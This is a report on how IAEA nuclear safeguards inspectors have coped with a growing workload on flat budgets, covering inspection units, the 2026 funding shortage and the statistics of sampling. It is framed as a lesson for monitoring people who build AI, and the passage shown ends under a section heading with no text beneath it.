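# How IAEA inspectors coped with a growing workload on a flat budget, and what it suggests for monitoring AI workers

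## What IAEA inspectors check, and how the load has grown

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that checks whether countries keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Its measures for doing this are called safeguards. For decades, the IAEA has faced the question of whether inspectors can keep up when what they monitor grows faster than their staff. The question has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because some proposals for an international AI agreement would verify compliance by monitoring the people who build AI systems, and their number is growing too.

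Most safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and each must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all of its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA carried out its first field inspection in 1962, and the first comprehensive agreements date from 1972 (IAEA 2022, foreword). By 2024, 182 of the 190 states under safeguards had such an agreement, according to the IAEA's summary of that year's results. India, Israel and Pakistan accept checks only on particular facilities. The other five are the treaty's recognised nuclear-weapon states, which offer the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA picks a few of them.

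### What an inspector does

A comprehensive agreement obliges the state to keep accounts of its nuclear material. The operator of each plant records what comes in, what goes out and what is on hand, and the national authority sends the IAEA reports drawn from those records. An inspector first compares the operator's records with the state's reports, then checks the records against the material itself.

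The difficulty of that second comparison depends on the plant. At a power reactor the material comes as fuel assemblies, long bundles of rods with serial numbers, so the inspector can count them. Counting alone would not reveal a dummy, so the inspector also measures some of the items. A handheld gamma-ray detector gives the enrichment of fresh uranium fuel, and a special viewer picks up the faint glow that used fuel gives off under water. Between visits, seals and cameras are used to detect whether anything has been opened or moved. If a container's seal is intact, or the footage shows no movement, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. According to an IAEA video shown at a conference in Vienna and reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, maintained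 nearly 1,400 cameras and collected nearly 1,000 samples.

Plants that handle material as powder, gas or liquid are harder. Nobody can count a solution of plutonium, so the inspector has to draw up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing were stolen, but measurements have errors, which grow with the size of the plant. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, and its operator can measure the flow to within 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's estimate. An inspector who finds 40 kg missing cannot tell from the balance alone whether anyone took it.

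Inspectors also verify a facility's design by walking through it with the operator's drawings and checking that the pipes, tanks and doors are where the drawings show them. They do this because a hidden pipe could carry material past the instruments. These visits start during construction and continue after a plant has closed.

At headquarters, other staff process the states' accounts, compute the balances for the bulk plants and have laboratories analyse the samples. They also buy satellite images, read trade data and open sources, and compare all of it with what each state has declared. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA describes a network of 26 qualified laboratories that splits the sample analysis with the agency's own laboratory near Vienna.

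### How much, how soon and how many days

The IAEA plans all this work using three units. One is the significant quantity (SQ), the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. One SQ is 8 kg of plutonium, highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, or low enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before use in a bomb, containing 75 kg of uranium-235. Expressing amounts in SQs lets the IAEA add up different materials.

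The timeliness goal is how quickly the IAEA aims to detect that someone has diverted one SQ. It is shorter for material that can be made into a bomb sooner. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) gave the goal for highly enriched uranium as one month. The goal was traditionally three months for used fuel, from which a state would first have to extract the plutonium, and one year for low enriched uranium.

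These two units determine the workload. The SQ determines how much an inspector has to measure to notice a loss, and the timeliness goal determines how often inspectors have to return. A store of highly enriched uranium may need checking every month even if nothing in it moves.

The unit of inspection effort is the person-day of inspection (PDI), which is one inspector with access to one facility on one day, for at most eight hours. Two inspectors who spend three days at a fuel plant use six PDI. The IAEA's recent reports mostly use a broader measure, calendar-days in the field, which also counts design visits and the days inspectors spend travelling and resting. Calendar-day figures are therefore not interchangeable with PDI, and they overstate the time inspectors spent looking at nuclear material.

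### Iraq, 1991

Until 1991 the IAEA applied these checks almost entirely to what states had declared, and it missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium in Iraq. Iraq had joined the treaty and had a comprehensive agreement in force. Inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors with a far stronger mandate from the UN Security Council discovered the programme, partly at sites Iraq had never declared and partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

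The accounts of declared material had been correct, but they had missed the programme. From then on the IAEA had to check whether every state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the IAEA says that a comprehensive agreement already gave it the authority to do this, but only limited tools. So in 1997 its Board of Governors approved a model additional protocol, a further agreement that gives the agency more information and access so that it can look for undeclared activity. A state with a protocol in force has to report on things like uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and admit inspectors at short notice to places that hold no declared material. A state must have both agreements before the IAEA can reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use.

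Unlike counting fuel assemblies to check a country's accounts, searching for something that may not exist has no natural end, so somebody has to decide how much searching is enough. Most of this work is done at a desk. Visits under additional protocols, which the IAEA calls complementary access, made up 183 of its 3,011 field verification activities in 2018, or 6%. Analysts therefore do the extra work created by the growth in satellite images and open sources, and a count of inspectors or inspection days doesn't include it.

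### The growth in figures

The most detailed public figures on the workload are for 2018, because a law blog posted the complete *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). The IAEA normally restricts this annual report to member governments and publishes a shorter statement. The later figures in the table come from the IAEA's August 2025 report and Xinhua, except those for days in the field. Those come from Nuclear Engineering International, which quoted Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department.

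| | Earlier figure | Later figure | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material, in SQs | about 193,000 (2014) | 212,814 (2018) | +2.4% |
| Facilities and other locations | about 1,260 (2014) | 1,314 (2018) | +1.0% |
| States under safeguards | 182 (2018) | 191 (2025) | +0.7% |
| Additional protocols in force | 134 (2018) | 144 (mid-2025) | +1.1% |
| Verification activities in the field | 3,011 (2018) | nearly 3,000 (2025) | about 0 |
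| Calendar-days in the field | 13,611.5 (2018) | over 14,000 (2023) | +0.6% or a little more |
| Inspectors employed | 260 (2017) | 276 (2018) | +6.2%, one year only |
| Inspector-years available | 224 (2017) | 223 (2018) | −0.4%, one year only |

The two figures for 2014 were back-calculated from the percentages in the 2018 report. The periods differ from row to row, so the rates are only roughly comparable, and the definition of a day in the field had widened slightly by 2023. Still, the rates are enough to show that material grew fastest, the number of places and agreements grew slowly, and the effort in the field barely grew. If the stock of material has kept growing by 2% a year since 2018, it was about 244,000 SQs at the end of 2025.

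These rates are low, but the gap between them compounds. A stock that grows by 2.4% a year takes 29 years to double, which is far slower than the AI industry is growing. If material grows by 2.4% a year and days in the field by 0.6%, each day has to cover about 70% more material after thirty years. In its statement for 2023, the IAEA acknowledged that agreements, material and facilities had all increased and that its funding had not kept pace.

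The number of additional protocols has grown differently from the rest of the workload. It rose from zero before 1997 to 144 in 28 years, an average of about five a year, but the recent rate is less than two a year. In mid-2025, 47 states under safeguards still had no protocol in force, including some with substantial nuclear programmes, such as Argentina and Brazil.

### Why the series do not rise together

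The IAEA cannot measure its workload by counting SQs or facilities, because the effort each one requires varies enormously.

A large power reactor produces roughly 200 kg of plutonium, or about 25 SQs, in its used fuel each year it runs. The world can therefore add thousands of SQs a year without opening any new plants. The IAEA names plutonium in used fuel as the main source of growth between 2014 and 2018. But these SQs take the least work to monitor, because the fuel is heavy and dangerously radioactive, it sits in a pond or a steel cask, and one seal or camera can cover a great deal of it. Each cask added to a large store brings as many SQs as the first one did, but much less work for inspectors.

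Moving fuel creates work for inspectors, who have to verify it before it goes into a cask that nobody intends to reopen. This can make a closed power station more demanding than a running one. The IAEA also keeps applying safeguards to a closed plant until it has confirmed that the site is no longer usable. Storage sites were the fastest-growing type of facility over those four years, increasing by 8%, while power reactors increased by 3%.

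The places under safeguards vary just as much. Of the 1,314 in 2018, 593 were areas containing what the IAEA calls locations outside facilities, which hold small amounts of material. Another 257 were power reactors. Most of these are light-water reactors, whose operators open the vessel only every year or two to change the fuel, so inspectors can rely largely on a seal in between. But 34 were of a type that is refuelled while running, so inspectors need instruments that follow the fuel as it moves through. Only 91 places were plants that convert, enrich, fabricate or reprocess nuclear material. These plants have the measurement problem described above. At an enrichment plant, the machines that make reactor fuel could also make bomb material, so inspectors also have to check what the plant is doing, as well as its declared stock.

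The IAEA's estimates of what it spends on each state show the differences. In 2018 Sweden, with eight working power reactors, cost €1.5 million, while the Netherlands, with one power reactor and a large enrichment plant, cost €3.1 million. Lithuania had shut its last reactor in 2009 but still cost €2.0 million, most likely because its operator was moving the old fuel into dry storage at the time. The estimates include work at headquarters and at other facilities in each country, so they do not give the cost of inspecting a single reactor or enrichment plant. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with any rule that assigns a fixed number of inspectors to each site.

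The number of states under safeguards is the least informative measure of inspectors' workload. In 2018, more than thirty states cost the IAEA an estimated €24,000 each, while Japan, Iran and Canada together accounted for 39% of the spending it could assign to individual states. The EU (2026) welcomed Guinea and Somalia as the newest states to bring both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol into force. That matters for the treaty but will add almost nothing to the inspectors' workload. A new reprocessing plant in a country that has been under safeguards for fifty years would add a lot without changing the number of states.

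For the same reason, the fact that the IAEA carried out about as many verification activities in 2025 as in 2018 doesn't prove that it is falling behind. It may now check each SQ less thoroughly, cameras and better planning may have made some visits unnecessary, or the extra material may be mostly old fuel that needed little checking anyway. All three are probably true to some degree, but we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.

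### How many inspectors there are

Published counts of IAEA inspectors differ by a factor of almost three. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, wrote of "some 800 highly trained IAEA inspectors". The IAEA counted 276 at the end of 2018.

The larger figure seems to cover the whole safeguards department. At the end of 2018 the department had 757 regular staff, made up of 506 professionals and 251 support staff. Consultants, temporary staff, experts on loan and junior officers brought the total to 856. Most of these people analyse data, maintain cameras, write software, run laboratories or manage other staff, and never carry out inspections.

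It seems very unlikely that the number of inspectors has grown to 800 since then. New inspectors have to pass a six-month introductory course, and the IAEA reported that 11 people completed it in the year to June 2025 and another 11 had started it. An intake of that size would do little more than replace the inspectors who leave. Inspectors also spent only about 14,000 calendar-days in the field in 2023, including travel and rest. If there had been 800 of them, they would have averaged less than 18 days each. With 276 inspectors the average is about 50, which is much more plausible for people whose job is to travel.

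The number of officials designated as inspectors is different again, because designation is a permission to inspect in a particular state. The IAEA proposes officials to each state, which may refuse them or later withdraw its consent, as Iran did with several experienced inspectors in 2023. One person can be designated for many states, and officials whose main job is something else can also be designated. In 2018, 34 professionals from other parts of the department spent 719 calendar-days on verification alongside the 276 inspectors. A list of designated officials would therefore be longer than the list of inspectors, and it would be a poor measure of how much inspecting they do.

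The best figure for working out how many people a given load requires is smaller than any of these. It is the number of inspector-years the IAEA has available for field work, which leaves out section heads and directors, counts senior inspectors at half time and deducts the time new recruits spend in training. In 2018, 276 inspectors provided 223 inspector-years. In 2017, 260 inspectors had provided 224, so a net gain of 16 people added no capacity. The IAEA put 45 recruits through the introductory course in 2018, and trainees are included in the headcount before they can do the job.

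The IAEA has about 280 inspectors, unless the number has changed a good deal since 2018, in a department about three times that size. Each inspector spends about 50 days a year in the field. The 212,814 SQs of 2018 come to 771 per inspector, or 249 per person in the department. Anyone applying the IAEA's staffing ratios to another field therefore needs to decide whether to count only inspectors or the whole department.

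## The budget: zero real growth from 1985 and the cash shortage of 2026

The IAEA can employ only as many inspectors as its member states agree to pay for. Since the mid-1980s the states that pay the most have tried to stop its budget from growing faster than prices. In 2026 the IAEA also came close to running out of cash because many members, including the largest contributors, had not paid their agreed dues.

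### Where the money comes from

Every member state owes the IAEA a yearly contribution, called its assessed dues, which funds the regular budget. The General Conference, in which each member has one vote, sets the shares along the same lines as the UN budget, so the largest economies pay the most. The United States and China together owe 45%, or roughly $250 million a year, according to Carlson and Tilemann.

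Safeguards take about two-fifths of the regular budget. The rest goes to nuclear safety and security, nuclear power, the use of radiation in medicine and farming, help for developing countries, and management. Mayhew and Kirsten, in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, put the regular budget proposed for 2024 and 2025 at €427.7 million a year, with 39% for safeguards. By their figures, the safeguards share stayed between 38.3% and 39.4% every year from 2014 to 2023.

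One reason is that members want different things from the IAEA. Many developing countries value it mainly for technical cooperation, which includes training, equipment and expert advice for work such as cancer treatment and water management. They see little reason to pay more for inspections unless the programmes they use grow too. Mayhew and Kirsten name the balance between inspections and technical cooperation as the usual sticking point in budget talks, where members settle the regular budget and the targets for a separate Technical Cooperation Fund together. This link makes safeguards expensive to expand, because if every programme has to grow in step, an extra €10 million for inspections raises the whole regular budget by about €25 million.

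In 1971 IAEA members gave poorer states partial relief from the cost of safeguards, and the other states made up the difference. In 2006 they began to phase out this relief over 7 to 25 years, depending on a country's income. Poorer states therefore pay a growing share of any increase in the safeguards budget, which gives them more reason to oppose one.

States can also give extrabudgetary contributions, which are money, equipment or staff beyond their dues. The IAEA must pay for inspections out of the regular budget, but donors can fund supporting work, such as developing instruments and training staff. They have done so since 1977 through national support programmes, of which there were 23 in 2023. Donors usually earmark the money for particular projects. Some also lend "cost-free experts", whose salaries the donor government pays.

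### The Geneva Group's case, and the IAEA's complaint

In the 1960s the membership and costs of the UN's agencies grew quickly. The main Western contributors began to consult one another on how to restrain the costs, in what became known as the Geneva Group. In the 1980s, Carlson and Tilemann write, the group started to impose zero real growth across the UN system, under which a budget rises only with inflation. Later the group moved towards zero nominal growth, under which a budget does not rise and inflation reduces its real value every year.

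The large contributors had a reasonable case for limiting the budget's growth. When every member has one vote, states that pay very little can vote for programmes that others have to fund. The United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's dues but have two of about 180 votes in the General Conference. The IAEA's statute requires a two-thirds majority on the budget, but states with small dues could still reach that without the large contributors. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law to cut American payments to the UN and its specialised agencies unless they gave large contributors more votes on budgets. A ceiling on growth gave these states some of the same control without changing the voting rules.

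A ceiling also forces managers to drop old tasks before they take on new ones. Governments cannot easily judge whether an agency needs the money it asks for, and the people who run it nearly always want more. A single rule for every agency is crude but easy to enforce, because an exception for one would bring requests from all the others. The pressure probably did some good. The IAEA later found ways to inspect power reactors with fewer visits, and it would have had less reason to look for them if its budget had kept growing.

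The rule is a problem for safeguards because the IAEA doesn't choose its workload. When a state builds an enrichment plant or brings a safeguards agreement into force, inspectors have to cover it. A development agency with a flat budget can start fewer projects, but the IAEA can only inspect less thoroughly or find a cheaper way to inspect.

The IAEA took on new duties soon after the policy began. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 led to two conventions that gave the agency tasks, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. After 1991 it also had to look for undeclared nuclear programmes like Iraq's. The members made their main exception to the policy in 2003, when they agreed to a real budget increase, mostly for safeguards, phased in from 2004.

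In 2009 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the director general, told the Board of Governors that twenty years of zero growth had eroded the agency's ability to do its job. He had asked for more money about three years earlier and received what he called "a minor increase". In the speech, which the IAEA published, he said the agency's laboratory lacked the equipment for particle analysis, its most sensitive way of detecting nuclear material in samples. He said consultants had advised him that large savings depended on new management software, but members who wanted the savings had not paid for it. He also said some governments had suggested that the IAEA borrow from banks.

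ElBaradei also objected to the experts that donors were lending him. He counted 100 cost-free experts and other staff paid from voluntary contributions, about an eighth of the IAEA's professionals. He said they had not gone through competitive recruitment and were not necessarily qualified, but he took them because he could not do the work otherwise.

He was bargaining for a larger budget at the time, so he had good reason to make the situation sound bleak. But his claim about missing laboratory equipment was specific, and any government on the board could have checked it. He also pointed out that the large contributors disagreed with one another. The United States wanted to double the IAEA's budget within four years, while supposedly like-minded states insisted on zero growth.

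### What inflation did to the verification budget

Mayhew and Kirsten list the approved budget for nuclear verification, the programme that pays for safeguards, for each year from 2014 to 2023. The table compares these budgets with euro-area consumer prices from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

| Year | Verification budget | Euro-area prices (2014 = 100) | Budget in 2014 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
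| 2014 | €131.0 million | 100 | €131 million |
| 2019 | €145.3 million | 105 | €138 million |
| 2022 | €153.7 million | 117 | €131 million |
| 2023 | €163.8 million | 123 | €133 million |

Over the nine years the budget grew by about 1% in real terms, close to zero real growth. It gained about 5% while inflation was low, then lost most of that gain when prices jumped. From 2019 to 2023 the budget rose by 12.7% and prices by 17.6%, a real cut of about 4%.

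This may understate the loss, because the IAEA spends much of its money in Vienna, and Austrian prices rose by about 22% over the same four years. By that measure the cut was 7% or 8%. Neither index matches the IAEA's costs exactly, because most of those costs are salaries on the UN's pay scales.

The negotiations over the 2023 budget show how the loss came about. Members had approved a 1.7% rise before it was clear how high inflation would be. Director General Rafael Grossi then asked for a total rise of 11.6%, just to keep the budget level in real terms. A special session of the General Conference agreed to 6.6%. Applied to verification, the difference comes to about €7.7 million, or nearly 5% of that year's verification budget.

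Mayhew and Kirsten note that Grossi's original budget proposals for 2022–2023 and 2024–2025 both kept to zero real growth, whereas ElBaradei had refused to submit any budget he thought too small. By the 2020s, zero real growth had become the most that a director general requested, and the members bargained down from there.

A small cut in the total budget can mean a much larger cut in some of the things it pays for. Since 2022, the director general has capped staff costs at 75% of the IAEA's regular budget. Suppose staff costs are at the cap, and the budget is frozen for a year while pay and prices both rise by 3%. Staff then cost 77.25% of the budget, which leaves 22.75% for travel, equipment and contracts instead of 25%. After inflation, that money buys about 12% less than the year before. The IAEA can avoid this only by leaving posts empty.

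Donors pay for much of the remaining work. The IAEA's budget documents list an activity as "unfunded" when the agency plans to do it but has no money for it in the regular budget. Across all programmes, the unfunded total rose from €102 million in 2018 to €150 million in 2023, after a dip in 2020. For 2024 and 2025, the draft budget put unfunded operating work alone at €159.9 million a year, up from €128.7 million in 2023. Another €124.0 million a year was for technical cooperation. The regular operating budget provided 57% of the €749 million a year that the IAEA planned to spend.

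These totals do not show how much safeguards work depended on donors. Some unfunded projects may not have been important, since an agency that wants donations has reason to make a long list. But it is hard to explain the list's growth by the hope of donations alone, because the list grew in the years when inflation was reducing what the regular budget could buy.

In 2026 the members went further and gave the IAEA a zero nominal growth budget, which does not rise even with inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, each year of the freeze cuts the purchasing power of the verification budget by a little over €3 million, and the losses accumulate. After ten years the same number of euros would buy 18% less. In its June statement to the board, the European Union credited the IAEA's managers with finding savings to cope with the freeze, including in staff benefits (*EU Statement Any other business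 Financial situation of the IAEA*, 2026).

### The cash shortage of 2026

After its budget is approved, the IAEA still has to collect the money from its members. It tells each member what it owes, and the member has 30 days to pay. Any amount still unpaid by 1 January of the following year counts as arrears. Many states pay late, some because their own budget years start later, and the IAEA has to cover salaries in the meantime.

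The IAEA had a similar shortage in September 2023, when members owed more than €200 million and Grossi told the board that within a month he would be unable to pay salaries. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported that 44% of members were in arrears, including the major donors. Grossi could name only one precedent, from 1995. The United States let him use some of its money "in a creative way" to get through September 2023.

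The next shortage built up during 2025. That November, the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) repeated Grossi's description of a "serious liquidity situation" and noted that all EU members had paid in full. By the end of the year members owed the regular budget €124.2 million, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026), which called the increase unprecedented. The equivalent debt at the end of 2021 had been €81.2 million. (The figure for September 2023 is higher than both because it was taken during the year, when many states still had time to pay.)

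The unpaid €124.2 million is equal to nearly a third of the dues for 2025, or about three and a half months of the regular budget. The IAEA still used 99.8% of its regular budget that year to carry out the programme its members had approved. Because members had not paid all the money they had promised, it started 2026 with very little to spare.

In June 2026 Grossi warned the board that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. The EU replied that more than half of the members, including those with the largest dues, had not yet paid their contributions. It did not name them, but Carlson and Tilemann wrote that the United States and China had both increasingly failed to pay on time. They also wrote that Grossi had warned that the IAEA would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon.

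The IAEA's cash flow depends heavily on the United States and China. If they paid nothing, every other member paid in full on 1 January, and the IAEA had no reserves, its money would last for 55% of the year, until about 20 July. Most other members owe so little that a late payment from any one of them would have far less effect.

The IAEA did not shut down in August. Carlson and Tilemann wrote in September that the crisis was still going on but inspections were continuing at Iran's Bushehr power plant. It is unclear how much the United States and China had paid by then. The IAEA may have received enough from other members to keep going, or may have delayed some spending.

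There is also no clear evidence that the shortage stopped any inspections. The large gap in inspections that year was in Iran, where the IAEA stopped all field work in February because of the war. It resumed with a routine inspection at Bushehr shortly before the June board meeting (IAEA, 2026), but more money would not have got inspectors into the other sites. The shortage may still have delayed purchases, recruitment or travel elsewhere, which would be much harder to see from outside.

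The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects for a different treaty, was in a worse position by November 2026. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the organisation lacked a quarter of its €83 million budget and planned to pause operations in December. The United States, its largest contributor, had paid only about 20% of its dues for the year by mid-October, according to a Washington Post report relayed by ПРАЙМ in *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026).

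### Small budgets, late payments and influence

Managers at least know in advance when a budget is too small, so they can plan fewer visits, replace some visits with cameras, or measure a sample of the items in a store instead of all of them. The loss is gradual, and the members have agreed to it.

None of this helps much when members don't pay. If an agency depended on two states for 45% of its income and neither paid, it would still run out of cash in July, even if it had halved its costs and its members' dues. It would need a reserve large enough to last until they paid. The IAEA has a reserve, called the Working Capital Fund. In November 2025 the EU was waiting for Grossi's proposal on the fund, which members were to discuss together with the 2027 budget. But the money for a larger reserve would also have to come from the members, who had frozen the budget.

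Late payment also gives a large contributor influence beyond its vote. Under the statute, a member can lose its vote once it is more than two years behind. Carlson and Tilemann think this rule has prevented long defaults, but it doesn't affect a state that pays a year late every year. They call the delays by the United States and China "bullying behaviour" and say the delays could unduly influence the IAEA's programmes.

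The UN's finances offer an example of such influence. The United States owed the UN about $5 billion in August 2026, when it told Congress that it planned to pay $850 million. It had earlier demanded sweeping reforms in exchange for its continued support (Amiri and Lee, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*). Carlson and Tilemann describe no such demand over IAEA dues. A state may pay late only because it is slow or short of money, but the director general still has to consider what might annoy it while he waits for the payment, even if it never makes a demand.

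Voluntary money works differently, because the donor can choose what it pays for. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a record of US government spending plans, shows $95 million for the IAEA in an account that the State Department uses for voluntary contributions. That equals 38% of what the United States and China together owe in annual dues. A government can support a flat regular budget and still fund the projects it cares about. Carlson and Tilemann say that some governments did this, and they worry that it gives donors too much say over the IAEA's priorities. ElBaradei made a similar complaint in 2009, saying that the voluntary contributions he received came with "lots of conditions attached".

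The requirement to fund inspections from the regular budget limits this influence. A rich state cannot pay for extra inspections of a rival, and an inspected state has less reason to suspect that someone has paid to influence the inspectors. But it also prevents donors from directly relieving a shortage of inspectors. They can pay for a better detector or a training course, which may free some regular money for inspections, but the IAEA still needs assessed dues to send someone to use the detector.

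*Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”* (Findlay, 2025) suggests a fund into which states planning their first reactors would pay in advance towards the IAEA's safeguards work in their countries. Some of the money would then grow with the workload, which does not happen under zero real growth. The fund would cover only new nuclear programmes, though, and an inspectorate that took money from the states it inspects would need strict rules to keep those states from influencing the results.

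## Sampling and short-notice inspections at fuel plants

An inspectorate with a flat budget can save effort by measuring some of the items in a store and drawing a conclusion about all of them. The IAEA does this at every kind of plant. It has also applied the idea to time by visiting some plants on a few random days instead of on a schedule. In 1993 it tested such visits at a fuel fabrication plant, which turns low-enriched uranium into fuel for power reactors.

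### Why inspectors measure a sample

In a 2017 guide for designers of fuel plants, the IAEA says it uses sampling because it has limited resources and has to avoid disrupting the plant. Few operators would accept having every container measured. To measure one, inspectors may need the operator to fetch it from storage, place it next to a detector and keep other radioactive material away while the detector runs. For the most accurate results, inspectors take some of the material and send it to a laboratory.

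Even measuring everything would not produce certainty, because every instrument has some error. In its 2014 *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards*, the IAEA told its members that it could offer credible but not absolute assurance. It therefore plans its measurements around a detection probability, the chance that a given set of checks reveals a violation of a given size. It commonly uses 20%, 50% and 90%, which it calls low, medium and high.

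Inspectors first sort the items into strata, which are groups with similar material in similar amounts. Cylinders of natural uranium might form one stratum and finished fuel assemblies another. The inspectors then pick items at random from each stratum. If they always picked the containers nearest the door, the operator could put the full ones there.

### The sampling formula

The IAEA calculates the number of items to measure in a stratum with an approximate formula:

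n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items in the stratum, β is the IAEA's accepted chance of missing a diversion, and d is the number of items an operator would have to falsify to obtain one SQ. The number of items to measure is n, rounded up.

To see where this comes from, suppose an operator has emptied d containers and still reports them as full.

1. The inspector picks n of the N containers at random. Any particular container therefore has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping it.
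2. The inspector misses the diversion only if all d empty containers escape. The chance of this is about (1 − n/N)^d.
3. The IAEA wants this chance to equal β, so (1 − n/N)^d = β.
4. Taking the d-th root gives 1 − n/N = β^(1/d), and solving for n gives the formula.

Step 2 is slightly wrong because it treats the containers as independent. Once one empty container has been left out of the sample, the others are slightly less likely to be left out too. Krieger and Burr compare the IAEA's formula with the exact calculation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. The difference is usually small.

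A store might hold 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. To divert one SQ, which is 8 kg of plutonium, an operator would have to empty four cans, so d is 4. For a 50% detection probability, β is 0.5 and its fourth root is 0.841. The inspector can therefore skip 84.1% of the cans and has to measure the other 32. A detection probability of 90% requires 88 cans, and 20% requires 11. By the exact calculation, measuring 32 cans gives a detection probability of 50.5%, and 87 cans would be enough for 90%.

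To be certain of picking at least one of the four empty cans, the inspector would have to measure 197 of the 200.

### What happens when the store grows

Now suppose the store doubles to 400 cans. The sample needed depends on whether d grows too.

| Store | Cans to empty for one SQ (d) | Sample for 50% | Sample for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cans of 2 kg | 4 | 32 | 88 |
| 400 cans of 2 kg | 4 | 64 | 176 |
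| 400 cans of 1 kg | 8 | 34 | 101 |

If the operator adds another 200 cans of the same size, emptying four cans still removes one SQ, and the inspector has to measure twice as many cans. If the operator instead repacks the original 400 kg into cans half the size, the number of cans and d both double, and the sample hardly changes. However small the cans are, an inspector at a 400 kg store never needs to measure more than 35 of them for a 50% detection probability, or 116 for 90%.

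Sampling therefore saves effort at any given moment, but it offsets growth only when the size of a violation grows with the population. Opinion pollsters measure the percentage of people who hold a view, so a sample of about a thousand works nearly as well for a large country as for a small one. Nuclear inspectors don't have this advantage, because a bomb takes the same amount of plutonium no matter how large the nuclear industry gets. Whether inspectors of a growing workforce would have it depends on how many people a violation would involve.

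When inspectors measure only a small share of the items, the formula gives a sample of roughly 0.69 times the number of SQs in the store for a 50% detection probability, or 2.3 times for 90%. The 200 cans contain 50 SQs, so inspectors would measure about 35 cans for a 50% probability. The measuring work in a stratum therefore grows roughly in proportion to the SQs it contains. Splitting the material between sites does not reduce the total. Under the full formula, two separate stores of 200 cans need 32 measurements each, the same total as one store of 400.

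If the IAEA instead keeps the number of measurements constant, the detection probability falls. An inspector who still measures 32 cans after the store has grown to 400 has a 28% chance of catching the diversion. At 600 cans the chance is 20%, so the IAEA would have dropped from its medium detection level to its low one without cancelling any visits.

In its 2014 document, the IAEA reported that material under safeguards had grown 14% in five years. Much of that was used fuel, which needs little measuring, but sampling alone would not have absorbed any of the growth.

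The legal limit on inspection doesn't keep pace with the required sample either. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the yearly limit on routine inspection at a plant that handles plutonium is 30 × √L PDI, or 450 PDI if that is higher. L is roughly the plant's stock or yearly flow of plutonium in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant with 400 kg can receive up to 600 PDI a year. A plant with 800 kg needs twice the sample but can receive only up to 849 PDI, or 41% more. This matters only where the IAEA works close to the limit, but at a large enough plant the limit would rule out some of the inspection days needed, even if the IAEA had the money for them.

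### Taking a little from many cans

So far the operator has emptied whole cans, which any working instrument would detect. An operator who knows how inspectors sample could instead take a little from every can. In IAEA terms, an item is a gross defect if nearly all of its material is missing, a partial defect if a fraction is missing, and a bias defect if only a small fraction is missing.

*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains how the IAEA allows for measurement error. An inspector flags an item if the measured amount falls short of the declared amount by more than three times the instrument's typical error. This wide margin keeps false alarms rare, but it means an operator could steal some material without the item being flagged.

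Suppose the inspector measures 32 of the 200 cans with a portable instrument that has a typical error of 5%. The instrument flags a can only if at least 15% seems to be missing. An operator who empties four cans has a 50% chance of being caught. If the operator instead takes 40 g from each of the 200 cans, every can is short by 2%, and the instrument has only a 0.4% chance of flagging each one it measures. The operator's chance of being caught falls to about 12%. Measuring more cans with the same instrument would not help much.

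The inspector can respond by sending material from two of the 32 cans to a laboratory with a typical error of 0.5%. A laboratory this accurate detects a 2% shortfall about 85% of the time, and since every can is short, two samples give about a 98% chance of catching the operator. The operator's best choice is again to empty four cans, at a 50% risk of being caught. A few very accurate measurements are enough to detect the theft of a little material from each item, because the operator has to spread it over many items. If the operator takes a lot from each of a few items, inspectors need many measurements to find them, but these can be quick and cheap. This is why the IAEA divides its sample among up to three methods.

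Planners cannot know which strategy an operator would choose, so they calculate the detection probability for many different numbers of falsified items and use the lowest result.

The operator can also combine material from different strata. Bevill and colleagues analyzed a hypothetical but realistic enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of depleted, natural and enriched uranium, where inspectors made 137 measurements. To take a full SQ from enriched cylinders, the operator would have had to falsify two of them, with about a 17% risk of detection. Taking four-fifths of an SQ from one enriched cylinder and the rest from depleted ones lowered that risk to 11.2%. A sampling plan that looks adequate for each stratum can therefore be weaker for the plant as a whole.

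Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes every item in a stratum holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines the case where an operator empties as few items as possible. If a few of the 200 cans held 2.7 kg, three of them would be enough for one SQ, and a sample of 32 cans would have a 41% chance of catching the theft instead of 50%. Inspectors can reduce this problem by putting unusually full items in a separate stratum.

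### Material that passes through between visits

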